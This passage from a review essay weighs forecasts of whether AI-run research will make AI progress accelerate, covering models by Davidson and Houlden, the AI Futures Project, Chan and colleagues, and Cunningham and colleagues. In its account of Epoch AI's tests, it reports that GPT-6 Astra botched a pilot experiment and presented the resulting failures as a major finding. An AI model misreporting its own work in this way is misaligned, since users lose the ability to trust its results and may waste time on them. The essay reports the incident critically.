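The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves once AIs start doing the research. Davidson and Houlden draw on an earlier paper's survey of five AI researchers, whose estimates of the speed-up in overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of progress, it would have to improve 10 times as fast to produce that fivefold speed-up. When the same five people estimated each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied that software would improve 28 times as fast. Putting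 30 times the researchers and 30 times the speed into the equation gave a figure of 15 times.

A thought experiment supports the same conclusion. If an AI company had a thirtieth as many researchers and each thought a thirtieth as fast, its progress would probably slow a great deal, which suggests that the opposite change would speed it up a great deal. Davidson and Houlden still chose a median of 8, lower than most of their estimates, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy discoveries.

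The estimate of r started at 1.4, based on image recognition, and went through five adjustments. It rose to about 4 after allowing for better capabilities and for improvements made after pretraining, then fell to 1.2 after allowing for constant hardware and for ideas getting scarcer before full automation. The range around 1.2 implies a roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump.

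### How far software is from its limits

No program could make a pocket calculator think like a top expert. Software can therefore improve only so far on given hardware, and r must eventually fall. In the simulation, r drops by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that this could be badly wrong in either direction, since returns might collapse long before the limit or stay high until software had almost reached it.

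To guess how far away the limit is, they start with the human brain, which performs an estimated 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime. If the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 operations to train, matching the brain's efficiency would be a 10,000-fold improvement. They allow for anything between 100-fold and a million-fold.

The brain itself is probably far from the limit. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways to improve on it, with a guess for each.

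| Improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Learning from much more data for the brain's size | 10–100,000× |
| Studying only what is relevant to the job | 3–10× |
| Better teaching material | 3–300× |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3–100× |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3–10× |
| A better learning algorithm | 3–30× |
| Sharing thoughts directly instead of through language | 3–10× |

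The largest item comes from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, under which a model should be trained on about 20 tokens of data per parameter. The brain has about 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, counting one per second. By the standard for language models, it is far too large for its training data, though Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that this standard may not apply to brains.

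Multiplying the seven guesses gives a gain of about 7,000-fold to 10^14-fold. They lowered the top figure to 10^10 because it seemed extremely high and might count some gains twice. Including the gap between AI and the brain puts the limit 10^6 to 10^16 times above the first fully automated AI researchers. They assume that effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, so this range equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

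Even a million-fold gain would be far larger than any on record. The largest gain Davidson and Houlden mention is a 100-fold fall over three years in the compute needed to match GPT-2. The comparison with the brain is a decent reason to think that AI will improve beyond human level, but it doesn't show how much of that improvement researchers could achieve without new hardware.

### What the simulation predicts

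Davidson and Houlden measure the results in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace. Software accounts for half of that progress, so fitting three years of progress into one would require software to improve six times as fast as it has recently. The table compares their results with a simpler calculation of the chance that the initial speed-up is large enough, assuming the pace never changes afterwards.

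| Progress compressed | Simulation | Initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years into 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years into 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years into 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years into 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year odds are almost the same as the initial speed-up alone would give, because simulations in which progress accelerates roughly cancel out those in which it slows down. The feedback loop matters much more for short bursts, and ten years of progress in four months would be impossible without it.

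In a run with every input at its median, software at first doubles every 11 days instead of every three months. The pace then climbs from 8 to about 10 times the recent rate before r drops below 1 and progress slows. The first year brings roughly four years' worth of progress, nearly all of it due to the initial jump. On this account, progress speeds up sharply when AI takes over the research, but it need not keep accelerating for long.

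Davidson and Houlden also tried two variations. When developers had to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs, the odds barely changed. When AI took over the research gradually, over five years, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%. They attribute the increase to more generous inputs, because that simulation starts earlier, when software is further from its limits and r is higher.

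They conclude that AI progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as it has been, and might be more than 10 times as fast. They don't expect it to be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works. These estimates leave out growth in hardware, which would speed up progress further.

### Research taste

The AI Futures Project focuses on the quality of AI researchers instead of their number. In its model, AI first automates coding and then research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. After that, AI improves itself without human help. The group thinks taste is the main route to an intelligence explosion because a company with limited computing power can run only so many experiments. Faster coding eventually stops helping, but better taste can get more out of each experiment.

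Taste alone can keep progress accelerating only if it improves faster than ideas get harder to find. This happens in 38% of simulations with inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, whose group is known for expecting fast progress. In the median case, each doubling of the boost that AI gives to research takes 20% longer than the one before.

Progress can still be fast without it, because the model also includes growing computing power and better coding. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of full coding automation and a 43% chance that it arrives within three. His own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%. He thinks AI would also speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy, none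 of which the model covers. He also thinks AI researchers could turn to work that needs fewer experiments.

The group is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI research speeds up dramatically within a few years. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind that scenario. One reason was an error in the old model, in which doubling research speed doubled efficiency growth forever. In terms of Jones's law, its builders had unintentionally set β to zero.

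Some of that delay has since disappeared. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, because time horizons had grown faster than they expected. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought this automation would require from three years to one, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

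### Ten times the pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues make the most striking recent forecast. Their paper has unusually prominent authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Davidson and Eth are also authors, so the paper is not an independent check on their earlier work.

Their calculation uses the equation for AI researchers on fixed hardware. Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. The pace of progress rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, or about 17 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does at today's pace. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

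The forecast holds only if AI does all the research, r stays at its current estimated level, and neither computing power nor data limits progress. Chan and colleagues state these conditions and call the evidence preliminary and mixed. They also leave out any initial jump from the larger workforce, so their forecast is more cautious than Davidson and Houlden's in that respect.

Its acceleration, however, is much stronger than Davidson and Houlden's. The strength depends on λ − β, which is 0.39 here and 0.05 using Davidson and Houlden's medians. At 0.05 and the same starting pace, a tenfold increase would take about ten years instead of a year and a half. Both papers predict very fast progress, but most of it comes from a sudden jump in labour in Davidson and Houlden's paper, while all of it comes from the feedback loop in this one.

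A λ of 1.40 is also hard to reconcile with duplicated work, because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6. But the forecast doesn't depend on λ being this high. Lowering it to 1 while keeping r the same would delay the tenfold increase only to just under two years.

### Guesses and false precision

Much of this rests on a few people's judgement. Only five researchers answered the survey that Davidson and Houlden rely on, and nobody has measured the distance to the limits of software. If the assumed range for the initial speed-up were 1 to 16 instead of 2 to 32, the chance that the speed-up alone would compress three years of progress into one would fall from 60% to 35%, and the chance of compressing ten years into one would fall from 17% to zero.

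Davidson and Houlden largely agree. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, warn readers to take at most one significant figure seriously, and let anyone change the inputs on a website. They defend only the broad conclusion, which they note holds in both variations of the model. This is weaker support than it seems, because both variations use the same range for the initial speed-up.

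The AI Futures Project likewise says that only some of its inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. It defends this by arguing that forecasters who avoid models still make such guesses, but keep them in their heads, where nobody can inspect them. For example, the mistake about diminishing returns distorted the group's forecast, but the group could find and correct it because the assumption was in the model.

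METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects more specifically to one input to the AI Futures Model, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. Changing that input can move the forecast date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. METR warns that complex models are more prone to overfitting and recommends estimating directly how much AI speeds up work. Kokotajlo had already written that he would rather extrapolate the speed-up in coding if the data existed.

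This dispute is about when AI will automate research, and a firm date would not tell us whether progress accelerates afterwards. Kokotajlo trusts his group's model less on acceleration than on timing. He expected little new evidence about acceleration during 2026, and thought that disagreements over how to model the process mattered more than the values of the inputs.

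## The case that diminishing returns hold progress steady or slow it

Researchers who doubt that progress will keep accelerating usually think it is limited by something other than the number or skill of AI researchers, such as money, chips, the supply of easy improvements or the tasks that still need people. Some expect progress to slow down, while others expect only that it won't keep speeding up.

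### Paying for steady progress

Progress has been steady partly because its inputs have grown exponentially. Genewein and colleagues split the growth of effective compute into three parts. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as many dollars on hardware, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies also grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

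Growth of 2.5-fold a year can't go on for long. A company with 5,000 employees that grew at that rate would employ 48 million people after ten years. If an industry already spent 1% of the world's income and kept raising its spending 2.5-fold a year, it would need all of the world's income in about five years. The economist Basil Halperin calls this "running out of GDP" in a forthcoming paper. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Halperin, describe the argument that productivity may grow too slowly to support continued investment in AI research. Other limits could take effect sooner. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

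Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen if computing power grew more slowly. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute and that algorithms improve only through experiments, so computing power is the only input to Jones's law. In the long run, efficiency then grows r times as fast as compute, which gives

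growth rate of time horizon = k × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute

where k is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute. If k and r are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

To check that k is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic axes, the time horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line with a slope of about 0.45. Genewein and colleagues' figures imply that compute grows 3.75-fold a year. At that rate, with a slope of 0.45 and r = 0.95 (an estimate Whitfill and colleagues cite for OpenAI), the formula gives a time horizon that doubles about every seven months, as it did between 2019 and 2025. If spending stopped growing and only chips improved, each doubling would take about 23 months.

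One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, under which the company's computing power grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. AI that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a month would arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. AI that succeeds on such tasks 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on that trend. More distant milestones slip further because more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown. If growth halved at the end of 2028, for example, a milestone due at the end of 2029 would slip by one year, and one due at the end of 2032 would slip by four.

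The line also bends slightly downwards for the largest models. If that bend is real, AI that succeeds half the time on week-long tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

We can't use this forecast to judge whether AI-run research will accelerate, because it assumes that extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and apply their model only up to the start of a software explosion, if one occurs. When they added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation assumes staff grow 1.6-fold a year, and an AI workforce could grow much faster. Its effect would depend heavily on how much research needs experiments.

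Past spending doesn't settle whether progress will slow, either. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that companies have made progress by spending more, and that no AI had shown sustained self-improvement by November 2025. As evidence of diminishing returns, he notes that annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, shrank from 16 points to under 4. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. And under Jones's law, even if progress requires growing effort, r can be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI does the research.

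Money might also last longer than the simple arithmetic suggests, because better AI earns more, which can pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model. If doubling a company's computing power more than doubles what it can spend on new chips, growth accelerates even without better algorithms. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. But outside investors still fund much of the spending, and AI has hardly affected the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

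The argument from inputs is therefore a good reason to expect progress to slow unless something replaces the growth in spending and staff. AI systems that do research are the obvious candidate, but they may have to contribute a lot just to keep progress linear.

### Other technologies that help to improve themselves

AI would contribute to its own development, but chip design, teaching and evolution already have similar feedback loops, and none has run out of control. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay written when GPT-4 was a leading model, points out that better chips run chip-design software faster and that teachers train other teachers. In evolution, a fitter species becomes more numerous, which gives it more chances of useful mutations.

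The essay explains why with an imaginary factory that spends $10 million a year on production. The factory invests $5 million in research that makes production 3% cheaper. This saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself. The factory gets better at funding its own improvement, but far too slowly to set off runaway improvement.

Chip research has had very high returns, with r at nearly 5 in the rough calculation from Bloom and colleagues' figures, yet chip progress has needed more and more engineers. This is probably because faster chips did only a little of the engineers' work. A technology's progress accelerates by itself only if r times the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% improvement in the technology is more than 1. If 1% faster chips raised research effort by 0.1%, the product would be only about 0.5. If they raised it by 0.3%, the product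 would be about 1.5, and chip progress would have accelerated without any more engineers.

AI could be different because it might eventually do all of the researchers' work. In the earlier model with AI researchers on fixed hardware, a 1% gain in efficiency raises research effort by a full 1%. The history of chips is therefore a good guide while AI helps with part of the research, but a poor one once AI does all of it.

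The essay allows for a temporary acceleration. Smartphones improved very quickly from about 2010 to 2015, before the market filled up, and an invasive species can spread very fast until it covers all the available land. The essay predicts that generative AI will likewise level off well short of superhuman ability, and that rapid progress will resume only when researchers find ways to add abilities such as memory. It suggests that once AI matches human researchers, progress might double in speed for several years or merely continue at the existing pace. For comparison, extreme ultraviolet lithography, an expensive way of printing finer circuits, kept chips improving, but no faster than before.

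Growth would then be S-shaped, which most people who believe in a software intelligence explosion also expect. The two sides disagree about where the curve flattens, and we can't learn that from the history of other technologies.

### Picking the low apples

Even AI that makes real discoveries may soon run out of the ones it can make. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly. AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, pick more apples per dollar but can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples still on the tree is

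s × e^(−uH − vM) + (1 − s) × e^(−uH)

where s is the share within the agents' reach, H and M are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and u and v are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones.

Suppose that agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them five times as fast per dollar as people do (u = 0.1 and v = 0.5, with spending in thousands of dollars). The table gives the share of apples picked.

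| Budget | People alone | Agents alone | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 16% | 16% |
| $2,000 | 18% | 25% | 25% |
| $5,000 | 39% | 37% | 45% |
| $10,000 | 63% | 40% | 66% |

Agents do better on small budgets, but people overtake them at about $4,400. The best plan is to spend roughly the first $2,000 on agents and the rest on people. With $10,000, this achieves as much as people alone would with $10,900, so using agents helps, but only slightly.

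Agents find 25% of the available improvements with the first $2,000, but they find only another 9% when run again with the next $2,000. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated in spring 2026 that agents could advance a well-studied algorithm by as much as a professional would in a week to a month. But two agents would not do the work of two people, because they would look for the same improvements.

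In this model, each new generation of AI brings a one-time jump, after which people go back to removing the same fraction of the remaining apples per dollar as before. More familiar models, in which AI multiplies human effort or replaces researchers, predict a lasting change of pace. The jumps might be hard to see because companies release new AI models often and human discoveries create new openings for agents.

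Some early experiments fit this description. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on the training code of a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%. Karpathy had missed all of them, but they were mostly adjustments to existing settings. Cunningham and Shetty contrast such gains with Muon, an optimiser that came out of human research on a similar project and cut training time by 21%. Developers have since used Muon in models with up to a trillion parameters.

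METR (2026) measured the effect more carefully on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contestants and estimated that cutting the time by another 1% takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then had AI agents try to beat a March 2026 record on their own.

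The technology news site The Decoder reported in 2026 that each run in the test could spend up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The best agent was better value than a person only up to about $3,300, a small fraction of the estimated $250,000 of human work that had gone into the project. METR thinks a less wasteful set-up would have made the agents' improvements cheaper without making the largest ones much bigger.

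The obvious objection is that the agents keep improving. Of the four models in METR's test, only the two newer ones achieved anything, and The Decoder notes that several stronger models had come out by the time it reported the results. The test also left out people working with AI, which is how most researchers use it.

Cunningham and Shetty accept that more capable agents could set off an explosion in AI progress. Whether they do depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' present reach. Suppose one generation's reach rises by 10 percentage points, and the improvements this makes available raise the next generation's by 8. If each later step is also 80% of the one before, the steps never add up to more than 50 points. Progress accelerates if each step is larger than the one before, for example 120% of it. In terms of time horizons, progress accelerates if agents find enough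 improvements after each doubling to more than double the next generation's horizon.

A system can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself, as Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI. This is especially true if people wrote the procedure that improves the system and that procedure never changes. Rising scores over several rounds are therefore not enough to show that a system has become a better researcher.

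Recent results in mathematics suggest that a new generation of models can solve far more problems than people expect. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao on the problems left by Paul Erdős. AI had helped to solve about fifty of them, and about six hundred remained. Tao thought the next big advance in the models might solve a few more. Later in 2026, OpenAI's systems produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch and proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. Genewein and colleagues list both among the tasks that could soon become cheap.

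Agents may find fewer easy improvements in AI research than in mathematics, because a computer can check many proofs cheaply, while testing a new training method at full scale can cost millions of dollars. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect agents to find more easy improvements in work such as refining prompts and the software around a model than in pretraining. They expect jumps in progress rather than a lasting acceleration if agents can't also find much harder improvements, but they don't predict a slowdown.

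### The tasks that AI cannot do

In Tadepalli's model, the tasks that only people can do limit how fast research can go. Economists have studied this as a general problem of automation. Cunningham and colleagues trace their approach to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), in which Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived conditions under which automation makes growth accelerate. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones modelled the effect of AI on different fields of research. In this model, the gain depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the work.

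Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and its tasks have to happen one after another. If AI does 80 days' worth of the work ten times as fast, that part takes 8 days. People still need 20 days for the rest, so the project takes 28 days and finishes 3.6 times as fast. The table gives the overall speed-up for other cases.

| Share of work AI can do | AI 10× as fast | AI 100× as fast | AI instant |
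|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 4.8× | 5× |
| 95% | 6.9× | 17× | 20× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

If AI can do 80% of the work on a project, raising its speed from 10× to 100× human speed makes the whole project only about a third faster. Letting it do more kinds of work would help more. So AI could write code very quickly and still barely speed up research if people had to choose the experiments and interpret the results.

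However, the same arithmetic gives a reason to expect a late surge. When 99% of the work is automated, that extra tenfold gain in speed makes the whole project more than five times faster. Weak links can limit AI's effect for years, and progress can then speed up quickly as the last human tasks disappear. The example also makes the pessimistic assumption that no task can make up for another. If labour were cheap enough, a company with enough computing power might run many mediocre experiments instead of choosing a few good ones.

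Epoch AI's tests on its own work suggest that AI is still weak at important parts of research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports how six models did on tasks that the group's staff regularly perform, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The researchers graded the results by the standards they apply to people, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

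The models were better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at tasks that required judgement. For instance, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it gave other models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who didn't check the set-up could have wasted far more time on that result than the AI had saved.

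A second round in November included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although their ECI scores are about the same. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. These are some of the skills that the AI Futures Project calls research taste, and models with similar general capability scores can evidently differ widely in them.

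The tests are better evidence about full automation than about speed. A draft that meets 82% of the requirements fails the test, but it may still save its user hours, or waste hours if the mistakes are hard to find. Most of Epoch AI's work also differs from designing and training frontier models, which often produces results that are easier to score. Cunningham and colleagues think this could lead to a narrow acceleration, in which AI improves rapidly at tasks with checkable answers, including many that make algorithms more efficient, but much less at everything else.

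The weak links can also change. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. They expect the same to happen to other tasks as models become good enough at them. Their colleague Anson Ho had earlier tried to automate his own job, and AI failed at every task. He forecast that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade.

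## The case that the loop is close to the threshold but below it

AI can speed up research without doing a researcher's whole job. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, estimate how much each improvement in AI adds to research, and whether that is enough to produce another improvement at least as large. In September 2026 they roughly estimated that it isn't enough yet, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

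### Once around the loop

They describe AI research as a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the effect when the cause rises by 1%, and the strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities. If a 1% rise in one quantity raises a second by 2%, and a 1% rise in the second raises the first by 0.3%, the loop has a strength of 0.6. Each trip around it then turns a 1% gain into a further 0.6%.

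Algorithmic progress keeps accelerating without more people or computing power if

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The first term is r. In the simpler model of AI researchers on fixed hardware, research effort rises one for one with efficiency, so r alone determines the outcome. In this model, the other two terms have to be measured. One weak link can hold back the loop even if the other links are strong, but if better algorithms feed back into research by several routes, the strengths of those routes add up.

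### What one point must be worth

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, a method that works as long as efficiency grows steadily. They assume efficiency has tripled every year. Staff numbers at the leading companies and the supply of AI chips have grown about as fast, so r is about 1.

For the third term, they use the ECI, which rises 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e, and they assume that efficiency has the same effect as compute. A 1% gain in efficiency then adds 0.065 points. For the loop to reach the threshold, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by 1%, so a full point must raise it by about 15% (1/6.5). Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

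Nobody has measured that response directly, so they estimate it from a longer period. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside the coding agent Claude Code. There was then no firm evidence that AI helped engineers, and one influential study found that it made them less productive. In 2026, technical staff at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain in productivity over 16 points works out to about 9% per point.

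The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. For the loop to reach the threshold, staff would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive over the same 16 points.

A loop of that strength can't sustain an acceleration by itself, but if staff and hardware keep growing at steady rates, it eventually makes efficiency grow 1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3 times as fast as it would without the feedback. Two of the nine economists, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

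### What a fourfold uplift means

The 9% is probably too high. The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Staff compared their productivity with what it would be without AI help. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of roughly four. Mythos Preview is also a different model from Opus 4.8, so the uplift and the 16 points don't quite match.

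It also isn't clear what the staff meant by "fourfold". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026) points out that they might have meant, for example, that AI is worth as much to the company as giving every employee four working hours for each one they have now, or that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. The second claim is much weaker, because people use AI for low-value tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. The essay's best guess on the first definition is 1.55-fold, and it predicts that well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

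Other technical workers also report smaller gains. In a survey by METR (2026), they estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

Even an accurate figure for the gain in labour would overstate the gain in research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments. Redwood Research assumes that research progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, speeding up labour fourfold then speeds up algorithmic research only 2.15-fold. Redwood also estimates that about a third of AI progress comes from growth in training compute, which faster research doesn't affect, so AI progress as a whole would be 1.75 times as fast.

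Anthropic also puts the overall effect below twofold, but it thinks labour matters much less. It estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of around 40-fold, about ten times what staff reported. Redwood Research thinks about fivefold would be enough and asks Anthropic to publish its model. The gap matters a great deal for forecasts, because a fivefold uplift may be close while a 40-fold one is a long way off.

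The table shows how the strength of the loop changes with these estimates if r is still 1 and the ECI slope is still 6.5. The last row divides the growth in the survey by the 14 points the top ECI score gains in a year.

| Estimate of the gain | Size | Gain per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff survey | 4× | 9% | 0.56 |
| The same, adjusted for experiments | 2.15× | 5% | 0.31 |
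| Redwood Research's guess for labour | 1.55× | 3% | 0.18 |
| The same, adjusted for experiments | 1.27× | 1.5% | 0.10 |
| METR's survey, one year's growth | 1.5× | 3% | 0.20 |

All of these estimates could still be too high, because companies have been running much more AI as well as better AI. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. An elasticity should measure only the effect of capability, with the amount of AI labour held fixed, but the surveys also include the effect of running more AI.

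The loop seems to be below the threshold, but whether it is close depends mainly on whether we take the fourfold figure at face value. Errors in the other terms could move it closer to the threshold or further from it. If r were 1.8 instead of 1, the first row would reach the threshold, but the other rows would need an r above 3. If extra compute raised the ECI by only 8 points per tenfold increase, as it did for Llama 3.1, every figure in the last column would fall by almost half.

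### Why the figure is likely to rise

The 9% is an average over 16 points, and the gain per point may be higher for the latest models. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, the total gain would still be fourfold, but each of the last four points would have raised productivity by about 17%, which is above the threshold.

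They also suggest using company budgets to estimate how much research effort rises with AI capability. If a company spends its money efficiently, the effect of AI labour on research effort equals the share of the research budget spent on running AI. One extra ECI point is equivalent to running roughly 15% to 30% more AI labour. Multiplying this by the budget share gives the increase in research effort per point. If a tenth of the budget goes on running AI, the increase is only 1.5% to 3%. Reaching 15% would require spending at least half of the budget on running AI.

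No company has published that share. The 15% to 30% comes from dividing one older study's result by another's, and the two studies used different tasks and models. But the calculation gives a reason to expect a stronger loop, because companies are shifting spending to AI labour very quickly. OpenAI's 100-fold increase must have started from below 1% of its research compute.

The calibration also omits a second route. Better algorithms make AI cheaper to run, so the same chips can do more research. Cunningham and colleagues model this separately and think it is weak now, because agents in the NanoGPT test stopped finding improvements after a few thousand dollars. If it worked fully, and running costs fell as fast as training costs, the share of the budget needed to reach the threshold would drop to between a third and a half. Eth, Davidson and Chan's group base much of their case for an explosion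 on this route, so leaving it out accounts for part of the disagreement.

For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They cite a 2025 study in which the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median experienced forecaster 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The note for METR finds no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks.

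### Growth spurts

A growth spurt ends when the loop drops back below the threshold. The table shows a case in which two training processes each start with half the compute and AI improves only one of them.

| Efficiency of the improved process | Its share of compute | Overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 50% | 1× |
| 3× | 25% | 1.5× |
| 10× | 9% | 1.8× |
| 100× | 1% | 2.0× |

At the start, a 1% gain in the improved process raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. Once that process is three times as efficient, the same gain raises it by only 0.25%, which halves the strength of the loop. Overall efficiency has then risen 1.5-fold, and a loop that began at twice the threshold would have fallen to the threshold.

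Progress could speed up again if AI learned to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help less with new network designs, where checking results takes a lot of resources. A spurt of progress can also end because one technique has limited room for improvement, although some algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still improve much further.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

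An acceleration could stay narrow because the loop needs only the capabilities that help to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as opposed to the broad capabilities that matter for the rest of the economy. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so scaling might produce superhuman algorithm design while a shortage of good data still limits other practical work.

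Broad capabilities can accelerate too only if they keep responding to gains in efficiency. Suppose each 1% gain in efficiency speeds up efficiency growth by 0.2% but makes broad capabilities 0.3% less responsive to further gains. Broad capabilities would then grow about 0.1% more slowly after each 1% gain, even though efficiency was accelerating.

The division isn't clean. A narrow system working on a benchmark might discover an algorithm that needs far less data and keeps learning while people use it, which would help with almost everything. But the ECI consists of graded benchmarks, so it probably measures narrow capabilities better than broad ones. An acceleration on the index wouldn't show that the rest of the economy was about to speed up.

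### Money that buys chips

The analysis so far has treated computing power as constant, but companies can spend the money that better AI earns on more chips, then use those chips to improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their calibration partly because it is slower, but they show that its strength adds to that of the main loop. A company might therefore cross the threshold even if better algorithms alone would not be enough.

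Suppose the main loop has a strength of 0.56, r is 1, and computing power accounts for half of research effort. Their formula then puts the combined loops at the threshold if each ECI point increases spending on chips by about 4.5%. If the main loop has a strength of only 0.2, each point has to increase spending by about 8%.

AI companies' revenue has tripled each year while the top ECI score has risen 14 points a year, so revenue has grown about 8% per point. If better models had caused all of that growth, and if spending on chips had risen in proportion, the combined loops would already be at or above the threshold. Both assumptions are generous, because some of the revenue came from customers catching up with what older models could do, and spending depends heavily on what investors expect. The formula also leaves out the effect of rapid buying, which can push up the price of chips. Still,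 the economic loop is much too large to omit from a forecast covering several years.

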